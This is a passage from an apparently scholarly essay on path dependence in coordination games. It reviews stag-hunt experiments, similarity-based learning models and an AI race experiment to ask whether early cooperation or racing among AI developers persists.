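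The last two columns matter more for path dependence. With a threshold of 75 per cent, one session ended with everyone hunting stag and another with nobody hunting it. Some of this spread comes from differences between experiments. Dal Bó and colleagues find, for instance, that players with a threshold of 80 per cent hunted stag more often when they could expect more repeat meetings with the same partner. But sessions also diverged within a single experiment. Battalio and colleagues (2001) ran eight sessions with the same procedure and payoffs, in groups of eight. By round 8, the share hunting stag ranged from zero to 75 per cent.

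Risk dominance does not predict these outcomes well. In the pooled data, some sessions coordinated fully on stag even though hare was risk-dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues also conclude from their two datasets that risk dominance is not sufficient for most players to choose an action, because in some games only a minority chose the risk-dominant one.

The size of stag's basin of attraction, which is one minus the threshold share, is a better guide. From the first round on, players in the pooled data chose stag more often when its basin was larger, and the pattern grew stronger with experience. By the eighth round, when the basin was ten percentage points larger, the chance of choosing stag was about 18 points higher, and knowing whether stag was risk-dominant did not improve the prediction. Players therefore seem to learn more about how dangerous a game is by playing it, and when the threshold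 is high, a good first round is weak evidence that cooperation will last.

Dal Bó and colleagues then ran an experiment in which each player faced sixteen stag hunts at once in every round, with payoffs that differed between the games. Players again chose stag more often when its basin was larger. But at intermediate basin sizes, they chose it less often than players in the earlier experiments, who had only one game to think about. The payoffs of a game therefore don't fully determine how people play it.

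### Is it the past or the players?

A group that starts with a bad outcome may stay there because of who is in the group rather than because of how it started. Al-Ubaydli points out that the same people make both the early and the late choices. A group of cautious people will probably settle on the cautious outcome in the first round, and would probably do so again in the tenth even if they had forgotten the earlier rounds. To measure the effect of the past, an experimenter has to give similar groups different histories.

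Al-Ubaydli ran one of these games with 99 students in 2009. Each player chose between $3 for certain and a joint option, which paid $5 if most of the group chose it and $1 if not. After each round, players learned which choice had been more popular.

In one version, seven people played two rounds together. Al-Ubaydli then split them at random into two groups of three, leaving one person out, and each group played a third round.

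In the other version, three people played the first two rounds with four computer players. The computers all made the same randomly selected choice in both rounds. The people knew this, and since the computers were a majority, the best reply was to copy them. By the second round, everyone did. The three people then played the third round without the computers, starting from a good or bad precedent that they had not chosen.

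| Who set the precedent | Good outcome in round 3 after a good precedent | Good outcome in round 3 after a bad precedent | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 of 6 groups | 0 of 6 groups | 100 points |
| Computers | 9 of 9 groups | 7 of 10 groups | 30 points |

When people set their own precedents, early play seemed to determine all later play, as in the median game. But most groups given a bad precedent at random escaped it as soon as the computers stopped playing. Al-Ubaydli concludes that precedent matters, but that comparing groups that had set different precedents for themselves overstated its effect more than threefold.

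The 30-point estimate is imprecise. Al-Ubaydli reports a p-value of 8 per cent. If precedent had no effect, there would be about a 12 per cent chance that all three groups that ended badly came from the ten with a bad precedent. The 100-point estimate also rests on less evidence than it seems to, because the twelve groups of three came from only six original groups.

The last round was also easier than the first two because it was played in groups of three instead of seven. In a group of seven, the joint option is the better bet for a player who thinks each of the others is at least 42 per cent likely to choose it. In a group of three, 29 per cent is enough, because the player needs only one of the other two. This could help explain why seven groups escaped a bad precedent, but not why the human groups kept to their precedent, since they also played the last round in threes.

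A bigger problem is that the computers removed differences between groups, as Al-Ubaydli intended, but also removed what players learn about each other when people set the precedent themselves. Someone who has watched most of a group settle for $3 has reason to expect the same next time, even if the others chose it only because they were too pessimistic about one another. That expectation is a genuine effect of the past. After two rounds with the computers, players know only that the others can follow a majority. The effect of a precedent set by people may therefore be well above 30 points, though probably below 100.

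Al-Ubaydli suggests that attitudes to risk explain part of the gap. After the game, he had players choose between pairs of lotteries and estimated each player's attitude to risk on a scale where 1 means indifference and lower numbers mean more aversion. In the all-human sessions, players averaged 0.52 if they first chose the certain $3 and 0.67 if they first chose the joint option.

This difference is statistically significant but has little effect on the best choice. By Al-Ubaydli's formula, a player at 0.52 should choose the joint option if it has more than a 59 per cent chance of winning a majority, and a player at 0.67 should choose it if that chance is more than 56 per cent. Dal Bó and colleagues also found no effect when they paid players in chances to win a prize, a method meant to make everyone act as if indifferent to risk. Players' first guesses about one another may matter more.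 Al-Ubaydli did not ask players for these guesses, partly because he thought asking would change how they played.

Al-Ubaydli also warns that whatever led a group into a bad outcome may interfere with attempts to lift it out. If AI developers race because their founders are unusually tolerant of risk, one agreed pause will not change that, and they may race again when it ends. If they race only because each remembers the others racing, a pause could be enough to change what they expect.

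The students earned about $20 each for a 30-minute session. An experiment like this can show whether expectations persist, but its participants don't hire staff, borrow money or sign up customers. Such commitments could make a company's early choices last longer than a student's. However, a company losing billions in a bad equilibrium has a much stronger reason to look for a way out than a student losing $2.

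### An AI race with human players

None of these games involved technology. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, one of the theorists who wrote *To regulate or not*, had people play a simplified AI race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main regressions cover 338 participants in 172 pairs.

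Each participant played a company competing with one rival. In every round, each chose safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Each got 1 point if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, it got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, for an average of nine. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

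Unsafe choices also increased the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the participant had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the participant made unsafe choices, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, someone who made unsafe choices in three rounds out of nine faced a risk of 20 per cent. Only a participant who won or tied could suffer a setback.

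As the second section mentioned, if players are either always safe or always unsafe, both outcomes are equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 51.5 and 92.1 per cent. The races with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent therefore each have two equilibria, but the threshold share is 68 per cent in the first and only 3 per cent in the second.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but from the second round on, participants chose it 56 per cent of the time in both races. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe choices, but these attitudes did not.

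The researchers added the race with a maximum risk of 10 per cent after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model. Participants in this race chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time, significantly more than in the other two races. But these participants took part later than the others, and 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent of those in the race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. The difference in unsafe choices is smaller and no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

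The 3 per cent threshold matters less if players can switch between safe and unsafe conduct during the race. Suppose a rival is always safe and the race lasts nine rounds. A player who is unsafe once and safe afterwards finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, one unsafe round in nine carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. The player's expected payoff is about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. So when players can switch, always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

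When Fernández Domingos and Han add strategies that copy the rival's last move, the equilibria at 10 and 60 per cent risk all begin with an unsafe choice. At 90 per cent risk, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other, so neither ever chooses unsafely, but participants did so more than half the time. The evolutionary model that best fits the data needs a lot of noise. A player in the model who compares two strategies copies the one that earns 50 points more only 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance.

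### How much did the first round matter in the race?

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. Their fullest regression covers 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was that participants tended to make an unsafe move after their rival had made one. For someone who has just made a safe move and would otherwise make an unsafe one half the time, the estimated chance of an unsafe move rises to about 65 per cent after the rival makes one.

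A participant's first choice also predicted later ones, but more weakly. In the same regression, an unsafe first round raises a 50 per cent chance of being unsafe later to about 55 per cent. This effect is significant in a simpler regression but only marginally so in the fullest one. As with Al-Ubaydli's human groups, the first choice may not cause the later ones, because someone who is unsafe in round one may simply be the kind of person who is unsafe in round seven.

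The evidence on falling behind is more limited than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safely, being one step further behind raises a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe choice to about 57 per cent. The effect is barely statistically significant, and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the first-round choice. For participants who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect is zero or slightly in the opposite direction.

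Even the evidence that players respond to their rival's last move depends on the statistical method. In the model Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout, the association with the rival's last move is only marginally significant (p = 0.057). Two rivals may be unsafe in the same rounds because each responds to the other, or because chance put two bold people together. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as the effect of one move on the next. Al-Ubaydli's method could help isolate the effect of the first move. If participants raced against a computer whose first move was random, a lasting difference in their later choices could only come from that move.

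Online participants playing for a bonus of at most £5 are also a poor guide to how a company with a board, a safety team and years of planning would react to a rival's release. The finding that attitudes to risk don't matter may not apply when a setback could end a business.

A more basic difference from AI is that a setback in this race hurts only the company that suffers it, and coming second carries no risk. When the maximum risk is 90 per cent, a player whose rival is always unsafe can do better by losing on purpose. In a nine-round race, a player who is safe in the first round and unsafe in the other eight finishes half a step behind and earns 16.6 points. A player who is unsafe in every round earns 6.8 on average, because the two tie and each faces the full risk.

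A serious AI accident would probably also hurt rivals and people outside the industry. Suppose that either player's setback wiped out both players' earnings, with separate risks if they tied. At a maximum risk of 60 per cent, the threshold for being always safe instead of always unsafe would fall from 68 to 46 per cent, so safety would become risk-dominant. Whether people would be safer is untested, and there is reason to doubt it, because the threshold fell much more between the 60 and 90 per cent races without changing how often participants chose unsafe development.

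## How do players form beliefs from the outcomes of similar games?

In most of the experiments just described, people played the same game many times, but AI developers never do. Each decision about holding back a model comes with new technology, new rivals and new stakes, so a developer has to predict its rivals' behavior from cases that only resemble the present one. An earlier outcome that players use in this way is called a precedent, and a similarity function sets how much weight each past game gets. Two models of such learning lead to very different conclusions about first moves. In one, players extrapolate between slightly different games until their first moves no longer matter. In the other, a single surprising outcome can change which precedents seem relevant and switch a whole group from one equilibrium to the other.

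### Averaging over games that are nearly the same

In *Contagion through learning*, Steiner and Stewart (2008) study players who meet repeatedly and play a slightly different game each time. Each player chooses between investing and staying out, which here stand for restraint and racing. Racing always yields a payoff of 0. Restraint yields θ if the other player also chooses it and θ − 1 if not.

θ measures how attractive restraint is in itself, and it varies randomly from game to game. When θ is above 1, restraint is best whatever the rival does, and when θ is below 0, racing is best. When θ is between 0 and 1, joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, and a developer should restrain if it thinks the probability that its rival will restrain is above 1 − θ. In the running example, θ is one-third, so the threshold is two-thirds.

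Both players see θ before they choose, but they have almost certainly never played a game with exactly that value. They therefore estimate the payoff from restraint by averaging what it paid, or would have paid, in past games:

estimate at θ = Σ g(θₛ − θ) × (payoff from restraint in game s) ÷ Σ g(θₛ − θ)

Here θₛ is the value of θ in past game s, and g is the similarity function. A player restrains if the estimate is above 0.

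Suppose a developer faces a game with a θ of 0.33 and remembers three earlier games. The weight it gives each earlier game falls linearly from 1 if θ is the same to 0 if θ differs by 0.1.

| θ in the past game | What the rival did | Payoff from restraint | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Raced | −0.70 | 0.7 |
| 0.35 | Restrained | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| 0.40 | Restrained | 0.40 | 0.3 |

The weighted average is −0.05, so the developer races, although its rival restrained in two of the three games. A developer that knows its own payoffs could instead use the same weights to predict only its rival's action. The weighted share of restraint is 61 per cent, and the developer needs 67 per cent to restrain at this θ, so it races under this method too.

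Steiner and Stewart's results cover both methods. The payoff-based method requires so little of players that they need not know they have a rival.

### How a choice spreads from game to game

Suppose that θ is equally likely to take any value from a little below 0 to a little above 1. Suppose also that players weight all past games with θ within 0.1 of the present game's equally and ignore the rest.

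The worst start for restraint is one in which both developers race in every game. They still learn to restrain when θ is above 1, because restraint then has the higher payoff even if the rival races. After enough such games, the early period of racing hardly affects their averages. When a game with θ = 0.95 comes up, the similar past games are those with θ between 0.85 and 1.05. The rival restrained in the quarter of them with θ above 1, so the estimated payoff from restraint is 0.95 − 1 + 0.25 = 0.20, and both developers restrain here too.

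The developers therefore learn restraint in all games down to about 0.92. Those games then serve as precedents for restraint down to 0.85, and so on. Racing spreads upwards from 0 in the same way, even if both start with as much restraint as possible.

| Step | Developers have learned to restrain above | Developers have learned to race below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
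| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The two cutoffs meet at one-half, where the rival has restrained in half of the similar games and the estimated payoff from restraint is 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.

In the running example, θ is one-third. Racing spreads to this game at the seventh step, and from then on both developers race in it, whatever they did at first. If they compared only games within 0.01 of each other, racing would take 56 steps to reach this game, but the cutoffs would still meet at one-half.

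Restraint breaks down even if rivals have so far restrained in every game with θ above 0, because it is fragile when θ is near 0. A developer facing a θ of 0.05 finds that rivals restrained in three-quarters of the similar games, but it would need 95 per cent for restraint to be worthwhile. Developers therefore start racing in games just above 0, and those outcomes lead them to expect less restraint in games with a slightly higher θ.

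Steiner and Stewart contrast this with learning in a single game that never changes, where joint restraint sustains itself once it has begun, as in the first section. When the games vary, joint restraint loses this protection. The process resembles a global game, in which private doubts about payoffs spread along a chain like this one. Here both developers see the current game perfectly, but they act as if they had slightly misread it because they average over similar games.

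### Lopsided comparisons

The cutoffs meet at one-half because developers give equal weight to games slightly more favourable to restraint than the present one and to games slightly less favourable. Suppose they put a share q of the weight on the more favourable games, and that they compare only very similar ones. At the cutoff, the rival restrains in the more favourable games and races in the others, so the estimated payoff from restraint is

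qθ + (1 − q)(θ − 1) = 0

which gives θ = 1 − q. Developers learn restraint in the running example if 1 − q is below one-third, which means that q must exceed two-thirds. This is the threshold share again, because at the cutoff a developer expects restraint from its rival with probability q.

Steiner and Stewart (2007), in *Learning by Similarity in Coordination Problems*, work through a case in which the range of comparison is off-centre. If developers compare each game with those from 0.03 below it to 0.07 above it, q is 0.7, and they learn to restrain whenever θ is above 0.28. The threshold is 0.28 rather than 0.30 because averaging over better games also makes the present one look slightly better than it is. If the range runs from 0.07 below to 0.03 above, they learn to restrain only when θ is above 0.72. In both cases, the developers' first moves have no lasting effect.

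A company might give favourable precedents extra weight if, for example, its managers remember successful cooperation better than failures. But the model does not explain where such a bias would come from, and for any cutoff between 0 and 1, some similarity function produces it. Predicting racing in the running example therefore requires knowing that developers don't favour those precedents in this way.

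With more than two players, even balanced comparisons can give a different answer from a global game. Suppose that for each of ten developers, restraint yields θ if all nine others restrain and θ − 1 otherwise. In a global game, a developer at the cutoff thinks every number of other restrainers from zero to nine is equally likely. It therefore sees only a one in ten chance that all nine restrain, which puts the cutoff at 0.9. A developer that learns from similar games has a cutoff of 0.5, because its precedents near the cutoff are games in which everyone restrained or nobody did. So when one reckless company can spoil the result for all, developers that learn from precedents will restrain at much lower values of θ, though still not at one-third.

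### When first moves still matter

The prediction that history stops mattering depends on a large supply of varied games, including some in which restraint is obviously best and some in which racing is. If racing were never the obvious choice, it would not start spreading upwards, and developers that began the running example with restraint could keep to it. The prediction also requires developers to compare only closely similar games. If they compare more broadly and some kinds of game are much more common than others, the two cutoffs may not meet, and first moves still matter in the games between them.

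Learning is also slow. Steiner and Stewart report simulations by Hans Carlsson of a similar process, which took hundreds of rounds to settle when players' initial behaviour was heavily biased towards one choice. A company that made four comparable decisions a year would need decades to go through that many rounds.

The players are also as short-sighted as those of Koh and colleagues, so they ignore the fact that their choices will become precedents.

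Finally, a choice can spread only through an unbroken chain of similar games. If everyone treats the games on either side of some line as unrelated, neither choice can spread across it.

In *History as a Coordination Device* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2006), the games are coup attempts that are far apart, each made by a new population that knows how the earlier ones ended. Someone who joins gets a payoff of 1 if the coup succeeds and 0 if it fails. Someone who stays at home gets (x + 1)/2 if it succeeds and x if it fails, where x measures how good life already is and can be 0, one-half or 1.

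When x is one-half, the four payoffs are 1, 0, 0.75 and 0.5, a quarter of those in the running example. Joining corresponds to restraint and staying at home to racing. Joining is the obvious choice when x is 0, so the coup succeeds, and staying at home is the obvious choice when x is 1, so it fails.

People estimate the chance of success by dividing the weight of past successes by the total weight of past games. When they play a game with x = 1/2, earlier games with x = 1/2 have a weight of 1. A success at x = 0 has a weight of only one-half because people had less to lose in that game, and a failure at x = 1 also has a weight of one-half because they had more to lose.

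This rule makes the order of events matter. Suppose two countries each face three games in which joining is the obvious choice, one in which staying at home is, and two in which neither choice is obvious.

| Order of games | Forecast in first middle game | Forecast in second middle game | Outcome of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join, stay, join, join, middle, middle | 75 per cent | 83 per cent | Success |
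| Join, stay, middle, join, join, middle | 50 per cent | 50 per cent | Failure |

The first country has two extra successes in easy games before it meets a middle game, so its forecast is above the two-thirds threshold. The second country meets its first middle game too early and fails. That failure then outweighs successes in easy games that would otherwise have been enough to reach the threshold.

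If the two kinds of obvious game are equally common, this rule allows success to persist in the middle games as long as they make up more than a fifth of all games. If middle games are rarer than that, the obvious failures pull the forecast below two-thirds, and the middle games end in failure regardless of the early outcomes. Failure can persist in either case. For AI developers, early restraint would therefore be most likely to last if hard choices like the running example were common and developers saw few cases in which racing was plainly right.

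### Learning which precedents count

So far the similarity function has been fixed. In *Similarity Nash Equilibria in Statistical Games* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2023), players learn it from the same history they use to predict. *Learning What is Similar* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) uses "first-order induction" for predicting from past frequencies and "second-order induction" for learning which past cases are relevant.

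Their main example is the collapse of the Soviet bloc. Attempts to break free had failed in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Poland succeeded in 1989, after Moscow had adopted Glasnost, its policy of openness. A Hungarian deciding later that year whether to join an uprising could count all three attempts and get a success rate of one-third, or count only the one since Glasnost and get a rate of 1.

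In the model, people choose whichever of these rules would have predicted past attempts better. To test a rule, they use it to forecast each attempt from the others, then add up the squared errors, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If the rule leaves no other attempts to forecast from, the forecast is one-half.

| Attempt | Outcome | Forecast ignoring the era | Squared error | Forecast using the era | Squared error |
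|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1956 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Poland, 1989 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 1.5 | | 0.25 |

These two totals are from Argenziano and Gilboa (2022), an earlier version of the 2023 paper. The rule that uses the era does better, so the Hungarian counts only Poland and forecasts success with certainty.

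With the payoffs of the running example, that forecast exceeds the two-thirds threshold, so everyone joins. Joining is also the best reply to everyone else joining, so the forecast has selected an equilibrium. Argenziano and Gilboa call this a similarity Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is a best reply both to the forecast and to what the others actually do. If people had ignored the era, their forecast would have been one-third, they would have stayed home, and the uprising would very probably have failed.

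If Poland had failed, people could have correctly predicted all three attempts while ignoring the era, and nobody would have had reason to think that Glasnost mattered.

A first success in a new period has two effects. It raises the overall success rate, here from zero to one-third, which is not enough to change what anyone does. It also leads people to stop counting the old failures, which raises their forecast from one-third to 1. A single case can have this effect because of how error is measured. An unexpected success adds a full point of error if people group it with the failures, but only a quarter of a point if they put it in a class of its own, where they have no evidence and guess one-half. Separating out the success also makes the old failures easier to explain.

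Suppose a second attempt after Glasnost had failed. If people ignored the era, they would forecast a one-third chance of success for each of the three failures and no chance for the one success, for a total squared error of 3 × 1/9 + 1 = 4/3. If they used the era, they would forecast Poland's success from the new failure and the new failure from Poland's success, and be completely wrong both times, for a total of 2. They would therefore ignore the era again. The forecast would drop to one success in four attempts, and the next population would stay at home.

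The failure would have done much less harm had it come later. If it had followed three successes since Glasnost, the errors would be 1.33 using the era and 2.16 ignoring it, so people would still treat the period as distinct and forecast a three-quarters chance of success. When the failure follows only one success, people stop treating the period as distinct.

A single case can also lead people to stop using a distinction to predict outcomes. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) give the election of Barack Obama as an example. Before 2008, every African-American candidate for president had lost, so race helped to predict the result. They assume that a typical voter remembers fewer than ten such campaigns and about ten losing white candidates for every winner. Under those assumptions, one victory is enough to remove race from the similarity function. Voters then judge a black candidate's chances by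 the success rate of candidates in general, which is low but not zero.

### Which differences could have counted?

The Polish example does not explain why people looked at Glasnost in particular, since Poland differed from the two earlier cases in many ways. If people had sorted the attempts into Polish and non-Polish ones, the errors would have been exactly the same, 0.25 against 1.5, so the data fit both distinctions equally well. But Hungarians would then have counted only the two failures and forecast no chance of success. Argenziano and Gilboa's 2018 paper, which allows for many features, notes that the best-fitting similarity function need not be unique. The result for Poland therefore depends on people already sensing that a change of policy in Moscow might matter.

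Another, simpler explanation of the domino effect is that Poland's neighbours learned from its success that Moscow would let a satellite go, which made an uprising look less dangerous. Argenziano and Gilboa don't deny this, but they describe how a precedent could have had a large effect even if it had revealed nothing about the danger. We can't tell from the history of 1989 how much of the effect came about in that way.

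The second example is Israel, which replaced the lira with the shekel in 1980 without changing its fiscal policy, and inflation grew into hyperinflation. It introduced the new shekel in 1985 together with budget cuts, and inflation fell. In the model, people take a new currency as the start of a new period only if the first result under it is unusual. This fits both cases, but the example has the same weakness as the first, because the budget cuts could have reduced inflation under any currency.

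The model also assumes that everyone has the same payoffs. Suppose instead that people's thresholds for joining are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that an uprising's chance of success is the square of the share who join. If people expect an 80 per cent chance of success, 80 per cent of them join, which makes the true chance 64 per cent. If they anticipate this, only 64 per cent join, the chance falls to 41 per cent, and participation keeps falling towards zero. Even a very encouraging precedent would then not produce lasting participation.

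### Analogy classes and platforms

In Philippe Jehiel's 2005 theory of analogy-based expectations, players group games into classes and expect a rival to behave in every game of a class as it does on average across the class. Suppose that restraint is obviously best in 70 per cent of the games in a class, and that the rest are like the running example. A developer that groups them together expects at least 70 per cent restraint in every game, which is above the two-thirds threshold, so it will restrain in the running example even if its rival has always raced there. If racing is instead obviously best in that 70 per cent, the developer expects at most 30 per cent restraint and races.

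Steiner and Stewart point out that such classes have sharp boundaries, which can stop a choice from spreading between games. A choice can still spread across a boundary if players draw the boundaries in different places, because one player's class then overlaps two of the other's. They also note that models of this kind focus on lasting mistakes in players' beliefs, whereas in their own model the mistakes become very small but still determine the equilibrium.

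In Jehiel and Weber (2025), players choose the classes that minimize their prediction errors. This resembles second-order induction, except that players sort whole games into a fixed number of classes instead of deciding whether one feature matters.

In *Dynamic competition with network externalities* (2020), Halaburda, Jullien and Yehezkel study how history affects competition between platforms that become more valuable as more people join. Argenziano and Gilboa group this work with their own earlier paper and Steiner and Stewart's because, in all three, players form beliefs from past outcomes using a similarity function that is given rather than learned, and those beliefs select the equilibrium.

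### An illustration: do broken pledges count against a new one?

In a hypothetical industry, developers have made nine joint pledges to hold back a model until safety work was done. They kept three and broke six. They are now making a tenth, and for the first time outside inspectors will check that everyone complies. The payoffs are those of the running example, and all the numbers are invented.

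In Argenziano and Gilboa's model, the inspectors do not affect beliefs at first. No earlier pledge had inspectors, so their presence could not have helped predict past outcomes, and developers forecast from all nine cases. Their forecast is one-third, so they race. The model allows a small chance of success even when nobody is expected to cooperate, but it mainly explains what happens after a first success and does little to explain how to get one.

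If the tenth pledge holds, the error is 2.96 when developers ignore the inspectors and 2.78 when they take them into account. They therefore count only inspected pledges from then on and forecast that the next one will hold. If the tenth pledge fails, the errors are 2.59 and 2.78, so developers ignore the inspectors and forecast a success rate of 3 in 10. Argenziano and Gilboa show more generally that when the old record contains at least three cases of each outcome, a single case in a new period makes the period relevant only if it has the outcome that used to be rarer.

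The margin after a success is small and depends on developers guessing one-half when they have no comparable case. If they guessed below about 0.34, perhaps because pledges usually fail, they would dismiss the first inspected success as a fluke. Poland's case is less sensitive to this guess, since the rule that uses the era would stay ahead even with a default guess of zero.

An early failure is expensive to repair:

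| Inspected pledges broken so far | Inspected pledges that must hold before inspection counts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 |

Until developers reach these numbers, their overall forecast stays below two-thirds, so they keep racing, which makes the successes they need unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a good start can survive a breach. If developers keep four inspected pledges before they break one, they still take inspection into account, and their forecast is four-fifths. If they had kept only one, two or three, a single breach would make them ignore inspection again. Their judgement of which cases are similar becomes harder to change because each new case has to outweigh a longer record, whether or not that record favours the new feature.

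If developers make a very long series of pledges, with inspectors present at random for some of them, Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem allows four lasting patterns. Developers may nearly always hold back, nearly always race, hold back only when inspectors are present, or hold back only when they are absent. Each pattern has a positive probability, even if inspectors don't affect payoffs. History then determines both what people do and which features of a situation they treat as important.

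A developer in Steiner and Stewart's model would instead judge the tenth pledge by comparing how attractive restraint was, measured by θ, in each past pledge. It would give most weight to the pledges closest to the new one on that scale, regardless of whether inspectors had separated kept pledges from broken ones. If it gave equal weight to pledges made in easier and harder conditions, and the record was long enough, it would learn to race at a θ of one-third, however well the first pledges had gone. Inspectors would help only if they changed the payoffs enough to raise θ above one-half, or if developers put more than two-thirds of the weight on pledges made in easier conditions.

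Developers' learned sense of similarity could also interrupt this slow spread of racing. If they came to treat inspected pledges as a separate class, and racing was not obviously right in any case within it, racing could not spread into that class from outside. The first few inspected pledges would then determine what developers did in later ones.

Which model fits better depends partly on the number of precedents. In Steiner and Stewart's model, developers need a long record of cases that differ only slightly from one to the next, while in Argenziano and Gilboa's they can change their minds after one case that is clearly different from the rest. A young industry with a dozen pledges is closer to Argenziano and Gilboa's model. But that model assumes that everyone agrees on whether a past case was a success, and a company may keep the letter of a pledge while evading its purpose. If one developer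 counts the first inspected pledge as kept and its rival counts it as broken, the developer is certain of success next time, while the rival puts the chance at 30 per cent. The developer then restrains itself alone and gets 0, while the rival races and gets 3.

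## Do lessons carry over between similar games in experiments?

Experimenters can test how people learn from similar games by letting a group settle into a way of playing one game and then changing the game. In some of these experiments, groups kept cooperating after moving to a game with different rules and more choices. In another, which uses the payoffs of the running example, groups stopped cooperating as soon as one payoff changed.

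### Stag hunts with changing payoffs

Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2000), in *Strategic similarity and emergent conventions*, had people play a long series of similar but not identical stag hunts. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, later ran the same series of 75 games with new players. Hunting stag paid 370 points if the partner also hunted stag and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always paid y points. The computer drew a new y between 1 and 369 for each round, so the threshold share, y/370, ranged from almost zero to almost one. A y of about 247 gives the two-thirds threshold of the running example. The computer also added a random bonus to all the payoffs and often swapped the positions of the two choices on the screen, so players couldn't simply repeat their last move.

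In the original experiment, every group that settled on a convention hunted stag. Cooper and Van Huyck found the same in twelve groups of eight, whose members changed partners every round. They counted a convention as established if at least 80 per cent of a group's choices in the last fifteen rounds followed it. Only 51 per cent of players chose stag in the first round, but eight groups established a convention of hunting stag. Four of these hunted only stag, although hare was risk-dominant in eight of the last fifteen rounds. The four groups that established no convention hunted stag 70 to 79 per cent of the time.

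When the payoffs stay fixed, by contrast, some groups end with nobody hunting stag. The difference may arise because players treat all the games in the series as one. Suppose they expect 80 per cent of partners to hunt stag, whatever y is. They then hunt stag in every game with a threshold below 80 per cent, which is 80 per cent of the games, so their expectation comes true. The same holds for any other percentage. If some players also hunt stag in the riskier games, expectations rise and the others follow, so successes in easy games can support cooperation in hard ones. A few more choices of hare would lower expectations in the same way, so this explanation works only if players are somewhat optimistic at first.

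These games have the same form as Steiner and Stewart's, with θ equal to 1 − y/370. Their theory predicts that players learn to hunt stag only when y is below 185, but that prediction holds only if some games have an obvious best choice, and none in this series did. When experimenters later added such games to a similar series, play over 100 rounds still approached payoff dominance instead of dividing at the halfway point. The learning process may take hundreds of rounds, so this result doesn't refute the theory, but it makes the theory a poor guide to early play.

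### A five-dollar bet

To test whether a convention would carry over, Cooper and Van Huyck had two groups of eight learn to hunt stag and then play the minimum-effort game. Both groups soon fell back to the secure choice, the one with the best guaranteed payoff. In the stag hunt, each player had to trust only one partner, but in the minimum-effort game each had to trust all seven others.

They then designed an easier test. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned the most by matching the number at a particular rank, from lowest to highest, among the other seven players' choices. The rank changed from round to round. Everyone earned 260 points if all chose 7, but only 140 if all chose 1. The twelve groups that had played the stag hunts then played this game, as did another fourteen groups with no earlier experience.

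The groups that had played the stag hunts chose higher numbers. The difference was largest when payoffs depended on the lowest choices, where cooperation is hardest, and there was almost none when they depended on the highest. Groups that had hunted stag more often also chose higher numbers, but players' choices in the first stag hunt did not predict their later choices. Cooper and Van Huyck conclude that players had learned a general principle and that the result does not simply reflect their personalities. However, a single choice is a crude measure of personality, and the evidence comes from only twelve groups. In a test better suited to so few groups, the link between how often a group hunted stag and its later choices has a p-value of 0.06.

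Lessons also carried over between rounds of the new game, but there they reduced earnings. Players responded about as strongly to the previous round's result when that round's rank was far from the current one as when it was close. In the groups without stag hunt experience, the average choice fell from 4.22 in the first few rounds to 4.12 in the last few. In groups that kept the same rank for all 42 rounds, it rose from 4.27 to 5.16. This insensitivity to differences in rank is closer to Jehiel's broad analogy classes than to the fine comparisons in Steiner and Stewart's theory.

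### When only the lone racer's payoff changes

Duffy and Fehr (2017), in *Equilibrium selection in similar repeated games*, had people play games that differed only in the payoff to a player who races alone. Two players who both restrain get 20 cents each, two who both race get 10 cents each, and a player who restrains alone gets nothing. In one game the lone racer gets 15 cents, so all the payoffs are five times those of the running example. In another the lone racer gets 25 cents, which makes the game the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. Other groups played a less similar pair of games, in which the lone racer got 10 or 30 cents.

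The players were 140 students at the University of Pittsburgh, in fourteen groups of ten. Each round paired them anonymously and at random within their group. After each round they rolled a die, and a six ended the sequence of rounds. A group played about thirty rounds of one game over several sequences, then about thirty of the other, and then returned to the first. Because each round had a five-in-six chance of being followed by another, restraint could be an equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who raced would cause others to race, until racing spread through the whole group and hurt the player who started it. A precedent could therefore have determined which equilibrium a group played in either game.

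| Lone racer's payoff in the three stages | Restraint in stage 1 | Restraint in stage 2 | Restraint in stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, then 10, then 30 | 11% | 99% | 9% |
| 10, then 30, then 10 | 99% | 7% | 100% |
| 25, then 15, then 25 | 10% | 63% | 12% |
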